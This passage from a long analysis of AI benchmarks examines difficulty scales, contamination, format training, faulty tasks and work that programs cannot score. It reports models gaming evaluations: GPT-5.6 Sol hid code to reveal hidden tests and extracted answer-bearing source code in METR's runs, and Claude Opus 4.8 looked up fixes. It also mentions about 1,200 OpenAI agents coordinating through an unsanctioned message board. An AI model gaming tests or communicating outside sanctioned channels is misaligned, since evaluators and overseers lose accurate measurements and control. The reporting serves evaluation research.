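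Unlike item response theory, ADeLe places each model using only its own results, so a new generation of models can't shift the scale. ADeLe Team makes this argument against the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also argues that a single dimension, such as METR's human working time, leaves too much unexplained. ADeLe's levels still depend on written descriptions and on GPT-4o's reading of them, so the scale involves human choices, though these are written down.

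A single score would hide the differences between the models' profiles. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason did better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, they also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 problems tested that.

### How well the ratings predict success

A profile is useful only if it predicts which problems a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on each problem's 18 ratings and guessing score. They measured the predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen problem the model solved than to a randomly chosen one it failed. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

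| Problems to predict | ADeLe ratings | Language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Problems from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Problems from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 here because it gives every problem the same chance of success. The ratings clearly do better, and they lose less accuracy on unfamiliar material than the alternative does. But the bottom row is the one that matters for predicting success at new kinds of work, and accuracy there fell most for the reasoning models. For o1, the strongest model in the study, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.71.

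The researchers blame this partly on a shortage of very hard problems, since o1 often succeeded even at level 5, and they propose extending the scales to level 10. The shortage was already a limitation in early 2025 and is a far bigger one after Tier 4 and the Riemann proof. The first version also leaves out images, robotics and navigation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in April 2026 under the same title, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the method was developed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings for another purpose, to study propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

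ADeLe also assumes that people can name what makes a problem hard for a machine. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It describes a simple linear formula trained to predict a model's success on a question from the model's internal activity just after it had read the question and before it began to answer. The resulting measure of difficulty differed from human judgements and predicted the model's success more reliably than they did. The measure became harder to extract when models reasoned for longer, so it may be hardest to extract from the strongest systems. It also doesn't explain why a question is hard, and such explanations are the main attraction of ADeLe's scales.

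### What makes software issues hard for agents

In a narrower field, one can skip human ratings and look for measurable features of the problems. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, did this for software issues (reports of bugs or missing features in a program). They studied 45,769 issues that an AI agent running the model Qwen3-Coder had attempted about five times each. The agent succeeded every time on half of the issues and failed every time on a third of them.

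They computed 54 features and trained a program to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once. Each feature describes the reference solution, the repository (the project's files), or the wording of the request.

| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request only | 0.60 |
| Repository only | 0.84 |
| Reference solution only | 0.85 |
| All 54 | 0.86 |

The most important features were the number of lines to delete, the number of separate places to edit, and the distance between those places. Failure was also more likely in large repositories with many top-level folders. The issue's wording mattered mainly at medium difficulty, where at least one wording feature was among the five largest influences on the prediction in 70% of cases, compared with 7% for the hardest issues.

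Here the machine seems to have difficulty with much the same things as people. Earlier research found that people are more likely to introduce bugs when their changes are scattered over many files. Difficulty for people may therefore predict difficulty for machines better among software tasks than between software and other kinds of work.

The prediction is less useful than 0.86 suggests. The features of the reference solution are available only after somebody has solved the issue. Repository features are available in advance, but Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by issue, so issues from the same repository could appear in both the training and test sets. With about 29 issues per repository, the predictor may have partly learned which repositories the agent does badly in, and it could do worse on a new one. The data also come from a single agent and mostly from Python projects. Al-Haque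 and Johnson expect an agent with a better way of finding the right file might have much less trouble with large repositories.

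## When scores rise without the ability the test was meant to measure

SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI agents can make changes to real software projects. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's estimate only about 512 are sound, so at least about 75 of its passes came from broken tasks.

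The fourth premise of the argument from harder problems to AGI is that a higher score shows more ability, not better preparation for the test. Preparation is only one reason a score might not reflect ability.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still fail when the numbers are large, so its score may not be a valid measure of general mathematical ability.

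Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to read 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Researchers can also use scores to check whether benchmarks are valid. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they had to leave eight benchmarks out of the main analysis. Benchmarks from different categories often agreed on rankings as well as benchmarks from the same category. In a smaller comparison,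 sharing a format (multiple choice, exact answer, or marking by another model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, which would make good models do well at everything. Their result means that a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence of better reasoning in particular, but because they didn't control for general ability, it doesn't show that reasoning tests measure nothing.

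A test can also start out valid and become less so. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once people target it. AI companies advertise benchmark scores with every release, so they have good reason to work on whatever raises them. The law doesn't explain how a score stops reflecting ability, which matters because each kind of failure needs its own remedy. The test problems may be in the training data, or the developer may have trained the model on similar problems. An AI system may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and sometimes the problems are faulty.

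### Test problems in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a system's training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's reports used before SWE-bench Pro, was especially exposed to it. Each of its 500 problems is a real issue from one of 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. But programmers published the fixes long ago, and many companies train their models on public code.

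OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination. The company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could write out a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

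OpenAI also gives an example in which such knowledge helped. The tests for one problem require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so remembered details could account for all of that apparent progress. We can't tell whether they did, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved from memory or how many earlier models had solved. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the test no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. The audit makes that plausible, but it didn't measure how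 many points contamination adds.

### Training on the format

As with the ARC puzzles, a developer can raise a score by training on similar problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from wrongful practices such as contamination. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version, in which developers rank web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the highest-ranked. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied questions would probably miss them.

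The effect can be large. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied Qwen2.5-Math, a small open model that several research groups had trained further to improve its mathematical reasoning. The groups reported that their versions beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points.

Wang and Heckel then gave the original and all the improved versions the same preparation. Each model first trained on a single solved problem to learn the format. It then practised on the test questions without seeing the answers, and got a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often. Afterwards, the 27-point gap almost disappeared.

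The original model could probably already do most of these problems and had to learn how to approach the test. The preparation may instead have given it the same mathematical skill that the other groups had given their models, but this seems less likely, because a single solved problem can't teach much mathematics and the rewards came from the model's own answers. One of the improved versions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead. So some further training does add ability, but the published scores didn't show which training did. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figure of 27 points doesn't carry over to the leading systems.

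Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar result when they compared old and new models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Once every model had the same task-specific training, old and new models showed the same relation between scale and accuracy.

### Passing without doing the task

An AI system can also pass a test by exploiting the way it is set up. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

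The measured horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The figures differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success.

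The lowest figure is probably too low, because a model that cheats at a task might have been able to do it properly. The highest is almost certainly too high, because finding the expected answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The gap from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, that is more than 16 months of progress.

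METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

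SWE-bench Pro had a milder form of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' history. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that the coding tool maker Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, either in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

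Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the model's original score, but the score fell by only 14. If the other tasks were unaffected, the model could solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up without that help. A sensible programmer would also look up an existing fix at work, although doing so defeats the purpose of this test.

### Faulty problems

OpenAI's February audit also covered the quality of SWE-bench Verified's problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra features that it didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so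 a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

The 59.4% fault rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark because the 138 problems weren't a random sample. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect system would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. The recent slowdown in scores may therefore have come from the benchmark rather than the models.

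Faults like these also make contamination worse. A skilled programmer can't guess "get_annotation", but a model trained on the original fix may have memorized it. On such a problem, a model that has memorized the fix scores higher than one that is better at programming but hasn't.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. In the second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final judgment, and 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were found to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit published on LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. That range is lower, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy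 because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers in OpenAI's audit found this fault more often than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark. Faults can therefore raise or lower a score, so adding a few points can't correct for them.

### Artificial difficulty

Faulty problems are a particular concern when measuring progress by harder problems, because a faulty problem looks just like a hard one until somebody reads it closely. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes how task authors create such problems, sometimes unintentionally. They take a task that AI agents can do and remove words from the instructions until the agents fail. The agents then fail because they lack a fact they need, although the work itself is no harder.

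Bercovich reports that tasks sometimes go from very hard to very easy after a single bug fix. Suppose a task asks for a shop's total sales, and the tests expect the answer in cents, but the instructions don't say so. Nearly every agent may answer in dollars and fail, then pass once the words "in cents" are added. Halving the time limit can also make a task look hard, and the ARC-AGI-3 set-up that discarded a model's reasoning after every move arguably had a similar effect.

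A benchmark full of such tasks would start with very low scores. Scores would then jump when the designers fixed the instructions or developers learned the designers' habits, and the jump would look like rapid progress on very hard problems. Choosing problems because models fail them makes this more likely, since removing every problem that models can solve leaves the faulty ones in. For example, more than half of the 138 problems that o3 kept failing were defective.

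Bercovich checks a task by temporarily giving an agent the method and some hints. If the agent then succeeds, the difficulty lay in finding the approach, which is usually what the designer wanted to test. If it still fails, the tests may be faulty. It is also suspicious when many agents give the same wrong answer. These checks take time, and some Terminal Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours of work.

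### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues compared their 60 benchmarks on 14 properties to find out which ones saturate. They measured saturation by how closely the top five scores bunch together:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. The 29 benchmarks counted as saturated had an index of at least 0.7.

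The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, treating the test as 20 questions gives an index of 0.96, which they call very high saturation. Treating it as 400 gives 0.44, which is moderate. When they used n instead of √n for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The count of saturated benchmarks is therefore much less reliable than the comparison between them.

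Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, so hiding the test questions didn't seem to help. But the sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age. These eventually become saturated too, and models have since nearly mastered the second version of ARC-AGI, one of the examples of a durable benchmark.

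Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, which fits Goodhart's law, but the trend on its own wasn't statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error and that lowers the index.

### What the remedies fix

Keeping questions private protects the answers but not the format. It also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the questions, whereas the independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro could find them in its public tasks.

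Fresh questions give better protection and can reveal past contamination. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular older set. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new set for models in the Phi and Mistral families. It proposes a sealed exam in which developers submit their models before anyone outside the organising team sees the tasks. The organisers would publish everything afterwards, so outsiders could look for faults only after the exam. Each new exam would need to be placed on the same difficulty scale as the last.

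Developers can screen their own training data for overlap with test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test problems for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. This screening is good practice, but outsiders usually have to trust the company's account of it, and a model can still learn the test's format from training tasks that pass.

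The best remedy for format training is to prepare every model equally, as Wang and Heckel did. This requires permission to train the models, which companies with closed models rarely give in full. Faulty problems call for audits, which AI agents have made cheaper. Audits should include problems that models pass as well as ones they fail, or they will miss tests that are too weak. Dealing with cheating requires closing off shortcuts and reviewing what the model did.

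Reporting the cost of each run, as ARC Prize does, shows whether a developer got a higher score by using more computing. It does not protect against contamination and could even mislead, because a model that has memorised the answer needs little computing and so looks efficient.

### The case that the gains are real

Rising scores may still mostly reflect real gains in ability. On SWE-bench Pro, the leading score rose by 57 points in eight months. Broken tasks could explain only about 30 of those points, even if models failed all of them at first and passed all of them by the end. The other 27 or so must come from sound tasks. Models may have passed some of those by looking up the fixes, but Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the history and the web.

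Scores on different benchmarks also rise and fall together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's other scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.9 points. Memorising the answers to one test wouldn't raise a model's scores on the rest, but preparing for all the popular tests might. The correlation is therefore good evidence against contamination of a single benchmark and weaker evidence against broad preparation.

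In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it. Rankings that had contradicted each other then largely agreed, and a single number per model was almost enough to reproduce the whole table of scores. If high scores came mainly from preparation, equal preparation should have left little difference between the models, but they still ranked in a consistent order. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains and tests models on how-to instructions from the web, also checked whether format learning or memorisation could explain its gains, and found that neither could.

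The most convincing evidence that a test measures the intended ability would be that models with higher scores also do better outside it, but few benchmarks have checked. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which asks models to predict the effects of changes at companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their success at forecasting real changes. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the higher-ranked model was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. However, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at American banks. The differences in how well the models forecast the real changes could also be due to chance (p = 0.07).

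## Work that cannot be scored automatically

A task is verifiable if a program can check whether it was done correctly. It might compare a number with an answer key, run hidden tests on a piece of code, or confirm that a proof follows from its axioms. Most paid work can't be checked this way. No program can decide whether a manager hired the right person, or whether a scientist chose a question worth two years of effort. The fifth premise of the argument from harder problems to AGI is that problems with a scorable answer are representative of those without one.

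### Why testing and training favour the same tasks

Benchmark designers have practical reasons to prefer verifiable tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, and six runs on each produce 1,368 results per model. A program can score these quickly and consistently. An expert who spent an hour on each would need about 34 working weeks, and a second expert might score them differently. Designers also put everything a model needs into the instructions or files, so that every model faces the same problem. Understanding AI describes the tasks in METR's suite and most other benchmarks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified.

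AI companies also train models on tasks that can be scored automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, noted in October 2025 that the results were striking where answers are easy to verify. For instance, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of that year. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A company can use a second model to do the scoring, but the first model then learns to produce whatever the second scores highly, and those scores may be inaccurate.

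A model's measured ability could improve faster than its unmeasured ability. Among people, exam results are loosely correlated with good judgment at work, which is one reason employers look at grades. In a model, each round of training on verifiable tasks directly improves performance on those tasks, but improves other work only as far as the new skill transfers. A benchmark made of verifiable tasks can't measure this transfer. It may be substantial, since a model that has learned to find bugs in a test environment has probably also learned something useful for a real project.

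### Technical and organisational difficulty

Real work has several kinds of difficulty that most benchmarks leave out. The person doing it may lack information that a colleague has, or the goal may change halfway through. The people who have to approve the work may want different things. A bad decision may not show for months. Sometimes the hardest part is deciding whether the job is worth doing.

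*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) divides the difficulty of work into two parts. Technical difficulty is what remains when the worker already has the objective, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people or activities. The two can vary independently.

| | Low organisational difficulty | High organisational difficulty |
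|---|---|---|
| Low technical difficulty | Calculating current stock from the company's own system | Working out employees' service dates after a merger |
| High technical difficulty | Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification | Designing the protocol for a clinical trial of a new drug |

A service date is the date from which a company counts someone's years of employment. Calculating it may be trivial, but after a merger the relevant facts could be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some information may be confidential. Whom the worker asks first also matters when a deadline is approaching. A benchmark that supplied all the right documents and required only the date would remove nearly everything that makes the job hard.

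Barres and colleagues labelled 522 prominent benchmarks by whether their designers claim to include any of six organisational features: activities that depend on each other, scattered information, divided authority, dependence on timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work. Only 118 (23%) claim any of them. Benchmarks that include authority usually present it as a written policy, and those that include scattered information usually provide documents to reconcile. Work with colleagues is nearly absent. Some designers use language models to play the other people, but nobody has settled whether the models are valid stand-ins.

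Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written tasks and could profit from demand for new kinds of benchmark. The count also shows only that benchmarks rarely measure organisational ability, not that AI systems lack it. Barres and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. But agents that pursue the same goal and answer each other immediately have an easier job than someone who needs a reply from a busy benefits administrator.

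### Ratings of messiness

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Witkin quotes the list of "systematic differences" in Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper on time horizons. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

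Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how much this matters. They gave all but their shortest tasks one point for each of 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. This is some of the best evidence for the fifth premise, because it suggests that progress on clean problems comes with progress on messy ones, even though agents start out worse at the messy ones. However, the tasks cover only the lower half of the messiness scale, and a program could score even the messiest of them.

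### Passing the tests and passing review

A more direct check is to have a person judge work that a program has already scored. METR calls this holistic scoring. In a small trial in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real software tasks. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to use without further work.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a later, larger study. METR asked four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The developers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

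Reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted. They approved only 68% of these the second time, and METR divided the models' approval rates by that rate, so a model with 34% approval would count as reaching 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. It also rose by 9.6 points a year less, but the evidence for this is weaker.

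The difference looks much larger when expressed as a time horizon. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes based on the program's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success on every task greatly shortens the 50% horizon.

Some of the rejections were about style, but many were for code that didn't fix the problem. The tests in those cases were too weak, which a better benchmark could correct without a human judge. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually read the reviewer's comments and try again. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automatic scores are too generous than that models can't produce acceptable code.

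### Tasks that need judgment

METR has begun to test agents on open-ended tasks with no fixed answer. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions eight such challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary thinks. Yet the same agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a verifiable task that would take a person weeks.

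Kinniment and colleagues went further in November with tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article gives two accounts of the designs that are hard to reconcile. METR's employees considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, for example by being competent enough to discuss. Either way, the models improved within a year but still fell short of what METR could use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The ratings are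 opinions, and one such as "borderline" has no numerical value to plot over time.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton tested agents' judgment over a whole research project. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and model use. Because the results weren't online, the agents couldn't look them up or have learned them in training. The original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, could judge the agents' papers.

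The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the reviewers later found, but added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But giving up early and leaving money unspent are failures regardless of a reviewer's taste.

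### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data on messy work because its researchers give tasks to agents all day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed those tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

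Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table includes two figures from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
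| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

These rates aren't consistently higher for verifiable work. Agents did worst at writing serving code, even though anyone can check whether it runs and how fast it is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The kinds of work probably also differ in length, since looking at a training run may take minutes, so the table can't isolate the effect of a checkable answer.

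OpenAI's method of judging success also limits what the figures can show. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a researcher asks an agent whether an idea is promising, the outcome may not be clear for months. The hardest work to score is therefore the most likely to be missing, even from data on real work. The report also found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

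OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These changes could distort the trend in either direction, raising the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, or lowering the rate if researchers come to trust agents with harder tasks.

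OpenAI relied on interviews to assess judgment about what is worth doing. Its researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. GPT-6.2 Astra was released on the day of the November report, and some of the researchers who worked on its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers still thought they were better than the agents at choosing directions, though one had no confidence that this would last. They may have understated Codex's contribution, because people can overrate their own part in a shared idea, or overstated it, because their employer sells Codex.

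### Naam's case against the famous charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and the OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimates that METR's chart would imply roughly nine hours for current OpenAI models and six hours for Google's, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

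Naam blames a selection effect. Evaluators need tasks that a program can score automatically, so they end up with clear-cut ones, even within software. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict, so the gap is widening. If he is right, the fifth premise fails for the work AI companies most want to automate.

Part of the gap exists because the two sides count different people's hours, and an insider may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows the code, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam accepts the tenfold estimate and correctly replies that his gaps are larger, but a threefold gap would be a much weaker reason to call the charts wrong.

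OpenAI's task lengths are also less certain than METR's, because OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, while METR times people on most of its tasks. Even random errors in those estimates can distort an 80% horizon. Suppose agents succeed on 90% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks, but a quarter of the tasks labelled "ten minutes" really take four hours. The measured success rate for ten-minute tasks would be 77.5%, so the 80% horizon would seem to be under ten minutes, even though agents succeed on 90% of the tasks that really take ten minutes.

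The success threshold matters too. Naam fairly compares figures at the same 80% threshold, but many readers will compare his 16 minutes with the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, and METR's headline figures use 50%. The choice of threshold also affects measured growth. One can draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

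| Horizon implied by OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are crude, and the 80% row is weaker because it extends the curve far below two hours. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he made adjustments that this calculation doesn't. But the table shows how the same data can support both sides. Success on long tasks improved so much that the curve became flatter, which moved the 50% point a long way but barely moved the 80% point.

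Naam concedes that exponential growth can close a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His gap is 33-fold, which would take about five. Agents at OpenAI would reach the chart's present level in roughly two years at one doubling every five months, or about eight years at one every 19 months. The faster rate is the relevant one for researchers who check an agent's work and can discard the failures. Researchers at OpenAI still have to check, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

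## Whether solving harder problems adds up to general intelligence

The sixth premise of the argument from harder problems to AGI is that solving harder problems leads to generality. This could be false even if researchers had a sound scale of difficulty, tests that nobody could cheat on, and good evidence that scores carry over to work that no program can grade. A system could solve harder and harder problems in a single field and never become general.

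### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought that researchers who relied on this premise committed a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In his view, they assumed that AI lay at the end of a continuum and that every improvement in their programs, however trivial, moved them along it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this fallacy first among four that lead to overconfident predictions about AI.

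A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but it can't get much closer by climbing better or finding taller trees. An early rocket may rise no higher than the tree, yet engineers can build larger rockets on the same principle. Since height doesn't distinguish the monkey from the rocket, one has to ask whether the method that worked at the start will keep working further on.

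Pointing out the fallacy shows that early success is poor evidence that AI research is on the right path, but not that the path is wrong. Dreyfus had a separate reason for pessimism, which was that programs lacked common sense. Mitchell recalls that people hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward a new era of computing or toward general intelligence. Deep Blue had no general successor, whereas GPT-3's approach, with much more training, led to today's models. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how impressive the two systems were.

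### Chess as a first step

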